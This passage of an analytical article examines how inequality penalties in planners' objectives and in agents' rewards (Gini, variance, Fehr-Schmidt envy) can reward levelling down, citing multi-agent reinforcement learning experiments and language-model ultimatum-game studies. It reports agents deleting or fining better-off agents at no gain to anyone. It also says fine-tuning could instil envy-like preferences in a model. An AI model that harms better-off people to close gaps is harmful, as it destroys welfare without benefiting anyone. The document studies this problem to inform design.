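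They are also sensitive to units. Suppose λ is 0.05, which puts the line 10 above the mean, so the planner doesn't gain by harming the first person in A. If an engineer then records the same rewards in units a tenth the size, A becomes (100, 40). The first person is now 30 above the mean, and the planner gains by harming them. Rescaling has no such effect on a penalty for gaps, because the gaps and the total grow in proportion.

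Finance has the same problem. An investor who follows the approach Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952 values a high average return and dislikes variance. The investor's score is the planner's score with people replaced by equally likely states of the world, so it can fall when an investment pays more in its best state and no less in any other. *Avellaneda-Stoikov and Cartea-Jaimungal as One Framework* (2026) proves that such scores violate monotonicity, the principle that getting more in some states and less in none is never worse. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) makes the same point about scores that combine the mean with the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), whatever positive weight the standard deviation is given.

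The standard deviation is less of a problem than that result suggests when the number of people is limited. The best-off of *n* people can be at most √(*n* − 1) standard deviations above the mean, so the score always rises when anyone gains if λ is below 1/√(*n* − 1). This threshold is 1 for two people and 0.1 for 101. It falls to zero only if the number of people, or of states, is unlimited.

Financial theorists have partly solved this problem for variance. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) describes a modified score, due to Maccheroni and colleagues, that never falls when returns improve. In one of the paper's examples, the modified score treats every payoff above a cut-off as equal to the cut-off. A planner using it would no longer gain by harming the very well-off, but their losses above the cut-off would not lower the score.

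*DECAF* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) shows how severe a variance penalty can be in practice. In it, agents learn to estimate the value of their possible actions, and a central controller then allocates resources among them. The objective is (1 − β) times total reward minus β times variance. Because it uses the total and not the mean, the line is *n*(1 − β)/(2β) above the mean. One task adapts Jiang and Lu's four-agent grid. The models reported for this task used a β of 0.2, which puts the line 8 above the mean. But Kumar and Yeoh chose among their models using 0.1 times the total minus 0.9 times the variance, which puts the line only 0.22 above.

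That selection formula, applied to their published averages, ranks a method that earned nothing above one that left every agent better off. One of their methods earned a total of 88.63 with a variance of 13.38, and even its worst-off agent earned about 18, but it scores roughly −3.2. A competing method failed at the task and earned nobody anything, so its total and variance were both 0, and it scores 0. Nobody trained the competing method on this formula, so this is not evidence that a variance penalty taught it to do nothing. But a search guided by the formula alone would select its result. Kumar and Yeoh also report the total and the lowest individual reward, which make the failure obvious.

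### The Gini index, alone and as a discount

The Gini index is a common measure of inequality that does not depend on the units. One way to calculate it is to add up the gaps between every pair of people and divide by *n* times the total amount they have. It is 0 when everyone has the same and (*n* − 1)/*n* when one person has everything. In A it is 6/28, or about 0.21.

A planner that only minimises the Gini index will level down. Moving from A to B reduces the index from 0.21 to 0, its lowest possible value. Multiplying everyone's welfare by ten does not change the index. In *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2021) cite this kind of indifference as a reason to include efficiency in the definition of fairness, since without it, giving every user nothing would be as good as giving every user 100. They make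 the same criticism of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), on which Jiang and Lu based their measure of fairness.

Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, attribute the problem to the Gini index's division by the total, and identify a case where that division is harmless. A recommender system has a fixed amount of attention to distribute among the items it ranks, so if one item gets less exposure, others must get more. Levelling down is therefore impossible, and minimising the Gini index of exposure is safe. This no longer holds if the designer first divides each item's exposure by its merit, because the adjusted figures don't have a fixed total.

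In an economy the total is not fixed. *TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulates an economy in which a government learns to set taxes. In one version, the government is rewarded only for minimising the Gini index of income multiplied by the Gini index of wealth. In the paper's two-household illustration of the effect of taxes, a new wealth tax and a higher income tax cut the richer household's wealth from 1,040 to 416 and the poorer one's from 151 to 101. The Gini index of wealth falls from 0.37 to about 0.31, and the paper describes the change as promoting social equity.

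Both households have lost wealth. Public spending does not directly make up for the loss, because a household's reward in this model depends only on its consumption and working hours. The example shows how the tax formula works, not how a trained government behaves, and wealth is not the same as welfare. But if a government were rewarded only for a low Gini index, this outcome would increase its reward.

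The index gives even stranger results when it measures something bad, because it can fall when everyone becomes worse off. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, assign households to one of four services meant to prevent homelessness, and try to reduce the Gini index of the groups' average risk of becoming homeless again. If two groups have risks of 0.1 and 0.2, the index is about 0.17. If both risks rise by 0.1, it drops to 0.1. Their objective also includes the total risk, which counts against such a change, and they report how much the total rises as a "price of fairness". That figure does not show how the risk of each group changed, so a 5% rise in total risk could come with a real improvement for the worse-off group or with none.

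Using the index as a discount solves the problem. Multiply mean welfare by 1 minus the Gini index, and the total in the denominator cancels:

*mean × (1 − Gini) = mean − (sum of all pairwise gaps)/n²*

If the best-off person gains one unit, the mean rises by 1/*n* and the subtracted term rises by (*n* − 1)/*n*², so the score always rises, by 1/*n*². Multiplying the whole score by *n* turns it into total welfare minus 1/*n* times the gaps, which is just below the safe limit of 1/(*n* − 1). However, the best-off person's gains count for little. Among 100 people, a unit for the worst-off raises the score 199 times as much as a unit for the best-off.

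### Weights by rank

We can rewrite any of these gap penalties as a weighted sum of people's welfare, where each person's weight depends on their rank from worst-off to best-off. In the two-person example, subtracting half the gap gave the worse-off person a weight of 1.5 and the better-off person a weight of 0.5. In general, for *n* people, subtracting λ times the sum of the pairwise gaps from total welfare gives the person in position *k* from the bottom a weight of 1 − λ(2*k* − *n* − 1). If λ is greater than 1/(*n* − 1), the best-off person's weight is negative, and harming them raises the score.

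Economists call a score of this form a generalised Gini function when the weights get smaller towards the top and never fall below zero. If the smallest weight is positive, the score rises whenever anybody gains, so it never rewards levelling down. It also rises when a better-off person gives something to a worse-off person and the two don't swap places, because a unit adds more to the score when the worse-off person has it.

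Jensen (2003) defends the philosophical version of this idea.

In *What Is the Difference Between (Moderate) Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism?*, Jensen argues that egalitarianism can be defined without starting from a measure of inequality, as the view that a benefit is worth more the worse off its recipient is relative to others. The levelling down objection does not follow from that definition. This probably doesn't settle the dispute about whether levelling down is "better in one respect", since the same ranking can be described in two ways. For a designer, though, weights have a clear advantage over penalties, because a negative weight is easy to spot, while a penalty coefficient of λ = 0.02 looks harmless.

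Fair reinforcement learning adopted the generalised Gini function because it satisfies three principles at once. Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, set them out in an early argument for using such functions:

- Equal treatment of equals: swapping two people's positions should not change the score.
- The Pigou-Dalton principle: a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one should raise the score if it does not reverse their order.
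- Efficiency: a Pareto improvement should raise the score (the Strong Pareto condition again).

A plain sum satisfies efficiency but is indifferent to transfers, while the Gini index on its own favours transfers but violates efficiency.

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, adapted three standard learning algorithms to the function. They also valued its flexibility, since it approaches a plain sum when the weights are nearly equal and maximin when almost all the weight is on the worst-off person. In 2026, *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* described the function's use in the field as extensive.

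Every weight has to be positive to guarantee an efficient solution, as Do and Usunier state, but some definitions omit this condition. Zimmer and colleagues, for example, require only that the weights lie between 0 and 1 and strictly decrease, which they say ensures efficiency. Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 meet that requirement but give no weight to the best-off person's welfare.

Weng tested the function on a simulated road junction with eight lanes. The average wait was 420.72 time steps with a controller trained to minimise it. With a controller trained on the generalised Gini function, the average was 427.05, about 1.5% longer, but waits were spread much more evenly across the lanes. The function never gives a higher score for making some lanes wait longer when nobody benefits, but a controller that has learned it only approximately might still do so.

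A score that always rises with anyone's reward can also make useful sacrifices hard to learn. Kumar and Yeoh tested their allocation framework on four agents competing for one job over 100 steps. If one agent always keeps the job, it earns 100 and the others earn nothing. Handing over the job leaves it empty for a step, so switching constantly halves the total. In the best fair plan, the agents take a few long turns and earn 24 each. When the framework evaluated each agent's action separately, leaving the job never improved the score, because the agent lost its reward and nobody had yet taken its place. Kumar and Yeoh had to add a correction that compares an agent's claim to the job with what the others could gain from it.

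### Equality times productivity in the AI Economist

The best-known planner of this kind is the one in Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*. Four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade with one another and build houses for coins. The planner sets income tax rates, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the agents. One of the planner's two objectives is equality multiplied by productivity, where productivity is the total number of coins and equality is:

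*equality = 1 − (n/(n − 1)) × Gini*

The factor *n*/(*n* − 1) stretches the scale so that equality reaches exactly 0 when one agent has everything. Multiplying out the product gives:

*equality × productivity = total coins − (sum of all pairwise gaps)/(n − 1)*

The weight on the gaps is 1/(*n* − 1), which is exactly the threshold. An extra coin for the richest agent raises both the total and the penalty by 1, leaving the score unchanged. With four agents, the weights on their coins, from poorest to richest, are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. With two agents, the score is twice what the poorer one has, so A and B both score 8. If Zheng and colleagues had multiplied by 1 minus the ordinary Gini index, an extra coin for the richest agent would always have raised the score, but they adjusted the index to tidy up its scale, which removed that agent's coins from the objective.

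The planner can still benefit from the richest agent's work. It cannot burn coins, and whatever it taxes goes back to everyone in equal shares, so taxable earnings at the top can still raise the score. Taxes can also hurt the less skilled agents by reducing trade. Zheng and colleagues found that when the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the most skilled builder bought fewer materials, prices fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less. In the four-agent economy, the learned taxes moved 46% more wealth from the most skilled agent to the others than the comparison taxes did, and the less skilled agents earned 9% more from trading. That looks like redistribution, not levelling down. But it depends on the rules of this economy, because if the planner could destroy coins, the formula would give it no reason to spare the richest agent's.

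The planner's other objective, which Zheng and colleagues call utilitarian, is an average of the agents' utilities, weighted by the inverse of their incomes. It can fail the test outright. The weights add up to 1 and depend on income, so when a rich agent becomes richer, its weight shrinks and the poor agent's low utility counts for more. With the paper's own utility function, and leaving out the cost of labour, two agents with 10 and 100 coins give a score of about 9.7. If the richer agent has 1,000 coins instead, the score drops to about 8.9, although nobody is worse off. Fixing the weights in advance would remove the problem.

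The choice between the objectives also changes which taxes score best. A tax based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula always had a higher utilitarian score than a simplified version of the US federal income tax, but it often had a lower score on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore warns that the ranking of tax policies depends on the welfare function.

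### The formulas compared

The table applies six formulas to the three outcomes from the beginning. The last column gives the effect of slightly raising the best-off person's welfare in A.

| Score | A (10, 4) | B (4, 4) | C (8, 6) | Test at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total − 1.5 × gap | 5 | 8 | 11 | Falls |
| Total − 0.5 × gap | 11 | 8 | 13 | Rises |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 | Falls |
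| Mean × (1 − Gini) | 5.5 | 4 | 6.5 | Rises |
| Equality × productivity | 8 | 8 | 12 | Flat |
| −Gini | −0.21 | 0 | −0.07 | Falls |

Every formula except the Gini index used alone ranks C first. A designer who tests these formulas only in situations where the planner can transfer welfare will see them all lead to the same sensible transfer. Their results differ when the planner can take something from the first person but can't give it to the second. The planner then has to choose between A and B, and a penalty that seemed to favour sharing may lead the planner to destroy some of the first person's welfare.

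## Do inequity-averse agents harm those who are ahead of them?

When an inequity-averse agent is behind, a loss for the leader affects the agent's reward only by reducing its envy penalty. Whether the agent harms the leader depends on whether its environment allows it to and on how much reward it would give up by doing so.

### The price of harm

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, published their formula in 1999 to explain a puzzle. In some laboratory experiments people share money, or pay to punish one another, while in experimental markets nearly everyone behaves selfishly. For an agent in a group of N, the formula is:

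*utility = own payoff − (α/(N − 1)) × (sum of the others' leads over it) − (β/(N − 1)) × (sum of its leads over the others)*

Suppose m of the other agents are ahead and k are behind. The agent can pay c to destroy d of one leader's payoff, and nobody changes sides as a result: the leader is still ahead afterwards, and those who were behind are still behind. The agent's utility then changes in four ways:

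- It loses c of its own payoff.
- The leader's advantage shrinks by d, which cuts the envy penalty by αd/(N − 1).
- Being poorer by c, the agent falls further behind all m agents ahead of it, which adds αmc/(N − 1) to the envy penalty.
- Its lead over the k agents below it shrinks by c, which cuts the guilt penalty by βkc/(N − 1).

Doing harm therefore pays when:

*αd/(N − 1) > c × (1 + αm/(N − 1) − βk/(N − 1))*

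If the agent gives up nothing to do the harm, the right-hand side is zero and any positive α is enough. With only two agents, the condition simplifies to d/c > (1 + α)/α. An agent with α = 1 will give up one unit if that destroys more than two of the leader's units, and an agent with α = 4 will do so if it destroys more than 1.25.

Suppose that in outcome A, where the payoffs are 10 and 4, the second agent can destroy 6 of the first agent's payoff by giving up 1 of its own. It gains by doing so if α is above 0.2. The payoffs are then 4 and 3, so the agent that started with less now has even less. This is still levelling down, since the gap has shrunk from 6 to 1 and neither agent's payoff has risen.

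Harm becomes more expensive in larger groups. With α at 1, β at 0 and a single leader, an agent in a pair has to destroy more than 2 units for each unit it spends, but an agent in a group of five has to destroy more than 5. This is because Fehr and Schmidt divided the penalties by N − 1, so that inequality would matter equally in groups of any size. (An undivided penalty in a planner's score has the opposite effect and makes harm easier to justify as the group grows.)

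Guilt can lead to a different kind of levelling down, in which an agent that is ahead destroys its own payoff. An agent that is ahead of everyone gains from this if β is above 1, however large the group, because each unit it throws away reduces its lead over all the others. Fehr and Schmidt exclude such values because they think it very implausible that anyone would throw away a dollar merely to reduce their own lead, but they see no reason to put an upper limit on α.

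These restrictions are assumptions about psychology when applied to people, but an artificial agent's designer sets α and β, and the learning algorithm will run with a β of 2 as well as with a β of 0.2. Guilt is fairly benign when β is between 0.5 and 1. In a pair, the agent that is ahead would then rather give a unit to the other than keep it, because the gift closes the gap by two units, but it would still rather keep the unit than destroy it.

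### Refusing a bad offer

Fehr and Schmidt's main example of destructive envy is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of some money, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who refuses 20 out of 100 gives up that 20 to deprive the proposer of 80, which is levelling down at the responder's own expense.

For a responder offered a share s below a half, accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) and refusing is worth 0. The responder therefore refuses any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is a fifth of the money when α is one third and a third when α is 1. This threshold never reaches a half, so under this formula people always accept an equal split. To match the refusals recorded in experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that about 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1, and 10% have 4.

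The same people can look entirely selfish in a market. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, nine proposers competed to make an offer to one responder, who could accept only the highest. In all four countries where researchers ran the experiment, the responder was taking everything within five or six rounds. Fehr and Schmidt prove that this happens for any values of α and β. No proposer can prevent the inequality, so each might as well try to win.

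They then imagine changing the rules so that the winning proposer may withdraw the offer after the responder has chosen it, leaving everyone with nothing. A proposer with a high α might now destroy the whole surplus to avoid being behind. An altruistic proposer, who values the responder's gain, would never do so. So whether an envious agent does harm can depend on whether a single extra action is available, and a designer who tested the agent without that action would have no warning.

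### Deleting a neighbour's apples

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes and colleagues adapted the formula to compare agents' running scores rather than their rewards at each step. If one agent eats an apple now and another eats one five steps later, a step-by-step comparison would register two inequalities, although the agents have done equally well. Each agent's running score shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step, and any new reward is added to it. The agents can see one another's scores, and the envy and guilt penalties apply to the differences between these scores. An agent therefore counts as ahead if it has earned more in recent steps, even if it has earned less over the whole game.

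The clearest evidence that envious agents harm whoever is ahead comes from a game called Take apples. Two agents are in separate rooms, and the left room has twice as many apples as the right. The agent on the right can press a button that deletes all the apples the other has not yet eaten, but it earns nothing by doing so. A selfish agent did not press the button, but an agent with an envy term did, so the richer agent lost apples and neither agent gained any.

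Whether this is levelling down in the strict sense depends on when the agent presses. Suppose the rooms hold 20 and 10 apples. If the poorer agent waits until the richer one has eaten 10, they both end with 10. If it presses immediately, the richer agent ends with 0 and the poorer one with 10, so the gap is just as large but reversed. An envy term penalises the agent only for being behind, so it gives the agent no reason to wait.

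Hughes and colleagues also built two games with a button for giving. In "Give apples", the richer agent could add apples to the other room at no cost to itself, and in "Dictate apples", it could send over its own uneaten apples. Agents with a guilt term pressed the button significantly more often than selfish agents in both games, even when this could only lower their own payoff. An envious agent will evidently destroy apples if that is the only way to close the gap. But each game had only one button, so the games do not test what such an agent would do if it could also grow more apples for itself.

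### Fines in Harvest and Cleanup

In two larger games, five agents share a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when there are other apples nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Each agent gains by eating quickly, but the group does best if everyone holds back. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns no reward. In both games, an agent can fire a beam at another agent. A hit fines the target 50 and reduces the shooter's reward by 1, while a miss changes neither agent's reward.

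In Harvest, a single envious agent among the five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined agents that ate too fast. Even after the fines were subtracted, the group collected more reward in total than a group of selfish agents. Hughes and colleagues still call this way of cooperating "grossly inefficient" because fines used up so much of the reward.

Each fine destroys 51 units and helps nobody at the time. Taken alone, a fine that left its target level with the shooter would be levelling down. But the fines also changed how the agents ate, and the group collected more over the whole game than it would have done otherwise. We therefore cannot call the envious agent's policy levelling down if we are comparing it with selfish play. (Whether the punishment was worth its cost is a separate question.)

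Envy did not help in Cleanup, since fining an agent that stays in the orchard does not make cleaning the river more attractive. Guilt did help. In groups of five agents with a guilt term, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and the group earned a high total. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt penalty most quickly by cleaning, because this produces apples for the others and closes the gap by making those at the bottom better off. But nearly every agent has to have the guilt term, because selfish agents can easily exploit guilty ones.

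### A small lead and a large fine

Of the settings Hughes and colleagues tried, an α of 5 and a β of 0.05 gave the strongest results. This α is higher than the one Fehr and Schmidt gave even to the most envious tenth of people. A simple case shows how little it takes for an agent with these settings to harm one that is ahead of it.

Suppose one of the five agents is ahead of the shooter by g, where g is less than 49, and the other three are at least 1 behind the shooter. If the shooter fines the leader once, the leader loses 50 and the shooter loses 1, so the leader ends up 49 − g behind the shooter.

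| Part of the shooter's utility | Change |
|---|---|
| Own payoff | −1 |
| Envy of the leader disappears | +1.25g |
| Guilt towards the three agents behind shrinks | +0.0375 |
| New guilt towards the fined agent | −0.0125 × (49 − g) |
| Net gain | 1.2625g − 1.575 |

Once an agent is more than about 1.25 apples behind (g > 1.25), it gains on net from a fine that destroys 51 units of reward. If the shooter has 10 and the leader has 12, the fine leaves them with 9 and −38. Although the agent is supposed to dislike inequality, it has increased the gap from 2 to 47.

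This is worse than levelling down, which at least leaves people more equal. The fine is far too large for the gap, so it puts the shooter ahead, and with β at a hundredth of α, being ahead barely reduces the shooter's reward. Without the guilt term, the threshold would be 0.8, which is less than one apple. Raising β to 0.6, the value Fehr and Schmidt gave to the most guilt-prone 40% of people, raises the threshold only to about 5.6. Lowering α to 1, with β still at 0.05, raises it to 6, and making both changes raises it to about 20.

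The calculation covers a single decision. In the games, the penalties recur at every step until the lead fades, the fined agent can shoot back, and agents may not learn the action that scores highest under the formula. Even so, the calculation helps explain why agents in Harvest lost so much to fines.

Agents that fined others so readily may still have done some good because being ahead was a rough sign of greed. All five agents earned the same for each apple, so one that was ahead had probably been eating faster than the rest. In their theoretical account of why envy works, Hughes and colleagues assume that the fines fall especially on agents that take too much. That assumption is much less safe when some agents earn more than others for the same behaviour.

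### Unequal pay for the same apples

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) tested that case in *Fairness over Equality*, using a version of Harvest where five agents earned 0.5 for each apple and five earned 1.5. A low-reward agent that eats at the same pace as a high-reward neighbour earns a third as much, although neither has done anything wrong. The agents cannot fine each other, but they can zap each other with a beam that removes the target from the game for 25 steps.

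Demir and colleagues compared plain selfish learners with agents that had one of two fairness rewards. The first was the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues used, here with α at 3 and β at 0.05. The second was social value orientation, an idea from social psychology that describes how someone weighs their own outcome against other people's as an angle:

*angle = arctan(average running score of the others / own running score)*

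The designer chooses a target angle, and the agent's reward falls in proportion to how far its angle is from that target. At 45 degrees, the agent has as much as the others have on average, so a 45-degree target rewards equality.

In A, the second agent's angle is arctan(10/4), or about 68 degrees, and the first agent's is arctan(4/10), or about 22 degrees. Both are about 23 degrees from the target, so this reward penalises being ahead as heavily as being behind. Moving to B puts both agents exactly on target, but so would giving both of them 10, since the angle depends only on the ratio. The total still includes the agent's ordinary reward, so it depends on how much the agent itself has, but the angle part is the same whether the gap closes because the agent rises or because the others fall.

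The two fairness rewards failed in different ways. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalty on agents that had fallen behind. But eating an apple would have raised a low-reward agent's own payoff and brought it closer to the leaders, so the formula gave it no reason to stop. More likely, the penalty depended so much on what the other nine agents did that the low-reward agents could not learn the value of their own actions. The agents at the bottom did badly, but this was not levelling down, because no agent lowered the leaders' rewards.

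Under social value orientation, the group earned more and fought less than under inequity aversion. The two types of agent zapped others equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that low-reward agents targeted high-reward ones because removing them reduced the gap in rewards.

The figures do not quite establish that reading, though it is reasonable. They show who fired and who was out of the game, but not who hit whom. High-reward agents might have been zapping one another, perhaps because they were competing for the same patches, while low-reward agents fired at whoever was nearby. A count of hits for each pair of agent types would settle this.

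Even if Demir and colleagues are right about the targeting, the low-reward agents may not have been levelling down. A zapped agent is out of the game for 25 steps and leaves its apples for everyone else, so the agent that zapped it may well gain. The selfish learners in the same experiment also zapped one another a great deal, and those with low rewards did so more than those with high rewards. The experiment gives some evidence that a fairness reward directs aggression at the better-off, but Take apples is better evidence that agents will harm the better-off when they gain nothing from it.

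### Comparing each agent with its own best

Demir and colleagues attribute the problem to comparing raw rewards. They illustrate it with two prisoners who can each stay silent or betray the other. One has a previous conviction, which adds five years to his sentence in every case. If the prisoner without a record stays silent and the other betrays him, the silent prisoner gets 3 years and his betrayer gets 5. Comparing the sentences suggests that the silent prisoner took advantage of his partner, even though his partner betrayed him.

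They therefore locate each agent within its own range before making any comparison:

*adjusted score = (running score − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)*

The first prisoner's possible sentences run from 0 to 3 years, and the second's from 5 to 8. If both stay silent, they get 1 and 6 years respectively. Each then has an adjusted score of 0.67, so neither has reason to envy the other. If the second betrays the first, the second's adjusted score is 1 and the first's is 0, which correctly puts the betrayer ahead.

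Demir and colleagues made two other changes at the same time. They gave each type of agent its own weight on the fairness penalty, which in Harvest was heavier for high-reward agents than for low-reward ones. They also had agents pass on estimates of one another's scores when they met, so no agent needed to see everything. With all three changes, low-reward agents in Harvest started moving again under inequity aversion, and the difference in time out of the game disappeared under social value orientation. They did not test the adjusted scores separately, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from that change.

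The adjustment removes one reason for harming a higher-reward agent that is behaving well, but it does not remove envy from the reward. An agent at 0.5 of its range still gains when an agent at 0.75 loses something. The adjustment also leaves some inequality uncounted, since a low-reward agent can receive a third of its neighbour's reward and still count as the neighbour's equal. This is sensible if the aim is to detect greed, but not if the designer wants to help whoever has least.

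Using each agent's highest and lowest scores so far creates a further problem. An agent that others have always kept away from the apples will have a low maximum. Suppose its running score has never been above 2 and is now 1.8, while another agent's has been as high as 10 and is now 5. If both scores have been as low as 0, the adjusted scores are 0.9 and 0.5. The poorer agent counts as being ahead, so the richer one has an incentive to harm it.

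The adjustment also changes which values of the guilt weight β are safe. Throwing away one unit of reward now lowers an agent's adjusted score by 1 divided by the width of its range. An agent that is ahead of everyone therefore gains by destroying its own reward when its β is larger than that width, so Fehr and Schmidt's limit of 1 no longer applies. Agents with narrow ranges, who will often be the low earners, start to gain from this at lower values of β.

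### Equal because everyone did badly

Researchers often use inequity-averse agents as a baseline when they test a new method, and these agents often earn little reward. A low total and a small gap between agents can result from levelling down, or from the agents never learning to play the game well.

In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) trained groups of four agents in Harvest, with two starting near the apples and two further away. The inequity-averse group had the lowest Gini index of all the methods they tried, at 0.087. Their own method, which adjusts the learning step when an agent's interests conflict with the group's, had an index of 0.093. It also gave a higher average return and a higher return to the worst-off agent, so choosing a method by the Gini index alone would have left even that agent with less.

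The result does not show that inequity-averse agents made one another worse off, because selfish agents also did poorly in this version of Harvest, with an index of 0.136. Kim and Sycara blame methods that rely heavily on individual rewards, and they count inequity aversion as one of these. In Cleanup, the inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively and were not equal either, with an index of 0.536, against 0.522 for selfish agents.

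In an earlier experiment, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents in Cleanup and Harvest with the same fines of 50 (*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*). Because there were only two agents, we can use the reported total and measure of equality to work out roughly what each one earned.

| Game and reward | Total per step | Equality | Better-off agent | Worse-off agent |
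|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | about 0.10 | about 0.02 |
| Cleanup, inequity-averse | 0.14 | 0.60 | about 0.10 | about 0.04 |
| Harvest, selfish | 0.49 | 0.99 | about 0.25 | about 0.24 |
| Harvest, inequity-averse | 0.43 | 0.93 | about 0.23 | about 0.20 |

Neither game fits the pattern of levelling down. In Cleanup, the better-off agent earned about the same as under selfish training, and the worse-off agent earned about twice as much. According to Wei and colleagues, the agent that did no cleaning left some of the apples to the other. In Harvest, both agents earned less and the gap grew. These figures are rough, because the inequity-averse agents' results in Cleanup varied widely between runs and the Harvest comparison used a single random seed.

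The agents also learned not to fine one another. At the start of training in Cleanup, they acted randomly and issued so many fines that every group's total reward was negative, but they all soon stopped. An envy term therefore does not always make an agent aggressive, even when it can punish others.

Wei and colleagues proposed a reward that combines concern for fairness with concern for the other agent's payoff. In the simplest case, with positive payoffs, it is:

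*utility = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

Here a is the weight on the agent's own payoff, and lower values of ρ favour more equal payoffs. In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues set a to 0.3 and ρ to 0.2. With these values, the second agent has a utility of about 7.7 in A and 4 in B, so it would lose utility by destroying the first agent's payoff. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula with α at 1, the same agent has a utility of −2 in A and 4 in B. The results differ because Wei and colleagues' utility rises whenever the other agent gains, for any a below 1. Their agents earned a total of 0.31 per step in Cleanup, more than twice as much as the inequity-averse pair, and their payoffs were more equal.

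### Language models and unequal offers

An agent can behave as if it had an envy term even if nobody wrote one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from human writing, which includes many examples of people refusing insulting offers. In the ultimatum game, refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies have found that language models reject low offers in this game unless they are instructed to maximise their own payoff, though the extent varies with the model and the wording of the prompt.

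Emotion, or a model's imitation of it, also affects how often models refuse unfair offers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers tried to induce an emotion in models, which then acted as responders and answered each unfair offer with a single word. Most models refused more often after attempts to induce sadness or disgust than in a neutral condition, as people do in some psychological studies. The paper suggests that the models may have learned this pattern from descriptions of those studies. If so, the refusals may be poor evidence of how the same models would act in a less well-known situation.

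Other models hardly ever refuse offers. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, divide sums of 2 to 10 units, repeating each configuration 100 times. As a responder, it accepted practically any positive offer. They estimated its α at 0.454 and its β at 0.542, whereas in humans α is usually larger than β.

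The behaviour is more informative than the estimates, because the two are inconsistent. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, an agent with an α of 0.454 refuses any share below about 24%, so the model should have turned down offers of 1 or 2 units out of 10.

Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, report a similar pattern for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which played ultimatum games, trust games and prisoner's dilemmas over fifty sessions. Its estimated guilt parameter was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people, and its envy parameter (α) was 0.18, compared with 0.16. In a two-player version of Fehr and Schmidt's model, an agent with that α would give up one unit to harm someone ahead of it only if the other player lost more than about 6.6 units. These estimates suggest that GPT-4o is much more inclined to share than to reduce what others have.

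Training can change this trait, however. Chen and colleagues found that a few hundred training examples generated from a chosen utility function could shift the model's measured preferences towards that function. They list inequity aversion among the functions a developer could use in this way. A developer who used it with a high α would train the model to favour outcomes in which people who are ahead of it lose something.

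Language models also seem reluctant to insist on equality when they divide things between other people. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a problem in which exactly one allocation gave everyone the same payoff. People chose it more often than any other, in 32.6% of responses. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. The models still ignored the equal allocation in new problems where every alternative was much more unequal. This counts against the idea that language models will sacrifice anything to close a gap. However, a model dividing resources between others is in the position of a planner, with no share of its own that could lead it to envy those who are ahead.

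A more direct test is to let a model give up some of its own payoff to reduce another player's. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) describes a game in which two players start with 100 points each and can give the other 50, which the game doubles. The model is told that it gave and its partner didn't, which leaves it with 50 points and its partner with 200. It can then give up 6 points to remove 30 of its partner's. Neither player gains points from this, but the gap shrinks from 150 to 126. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, removing the points is worthwhile if the envy parameter α is above 0.25, so an agent with the α estimated for GPT-4o would not do it.

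A model that did pay might be retaliating rather than levelling down for the sake of equality, because the partner in this game has also behaved badly. To separate the two motives, the experimenters could hand out the 50 and 200 points by lottery and then offer the model the same choice. They could also put the model in the richer position, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does. That paper estimates a model's altruism and its dislike of inequality from choices the model makes when it is ahead and when it is behind, and it accounts separately for mistakes. *neuralFOMO* (2025), which proposes tests of envy-like behaviour, notes that few studies had examined whether language models change their preferences when they compare their outcomes with others'.

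## Can destroying someone's gains serve a purpose?

The envious agents in Harvest wasted a lot of reward on fines, yet their group still collected more than a selfish group did. A fine destroys reward without giving anyone any, so it can be worthwhile only as a deterrent, by changing what somebody does later. But people also destroy one another's gains in experiments where there is nothing to deter.

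### When a fine pays for itself

Economists study this with the public goods game. Suppose four players have 20 units each and can put any amount into a common pool, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. Each unit in the pool returns 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the player who contributed it. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free-rider ends with 44 and the others with 24 each.

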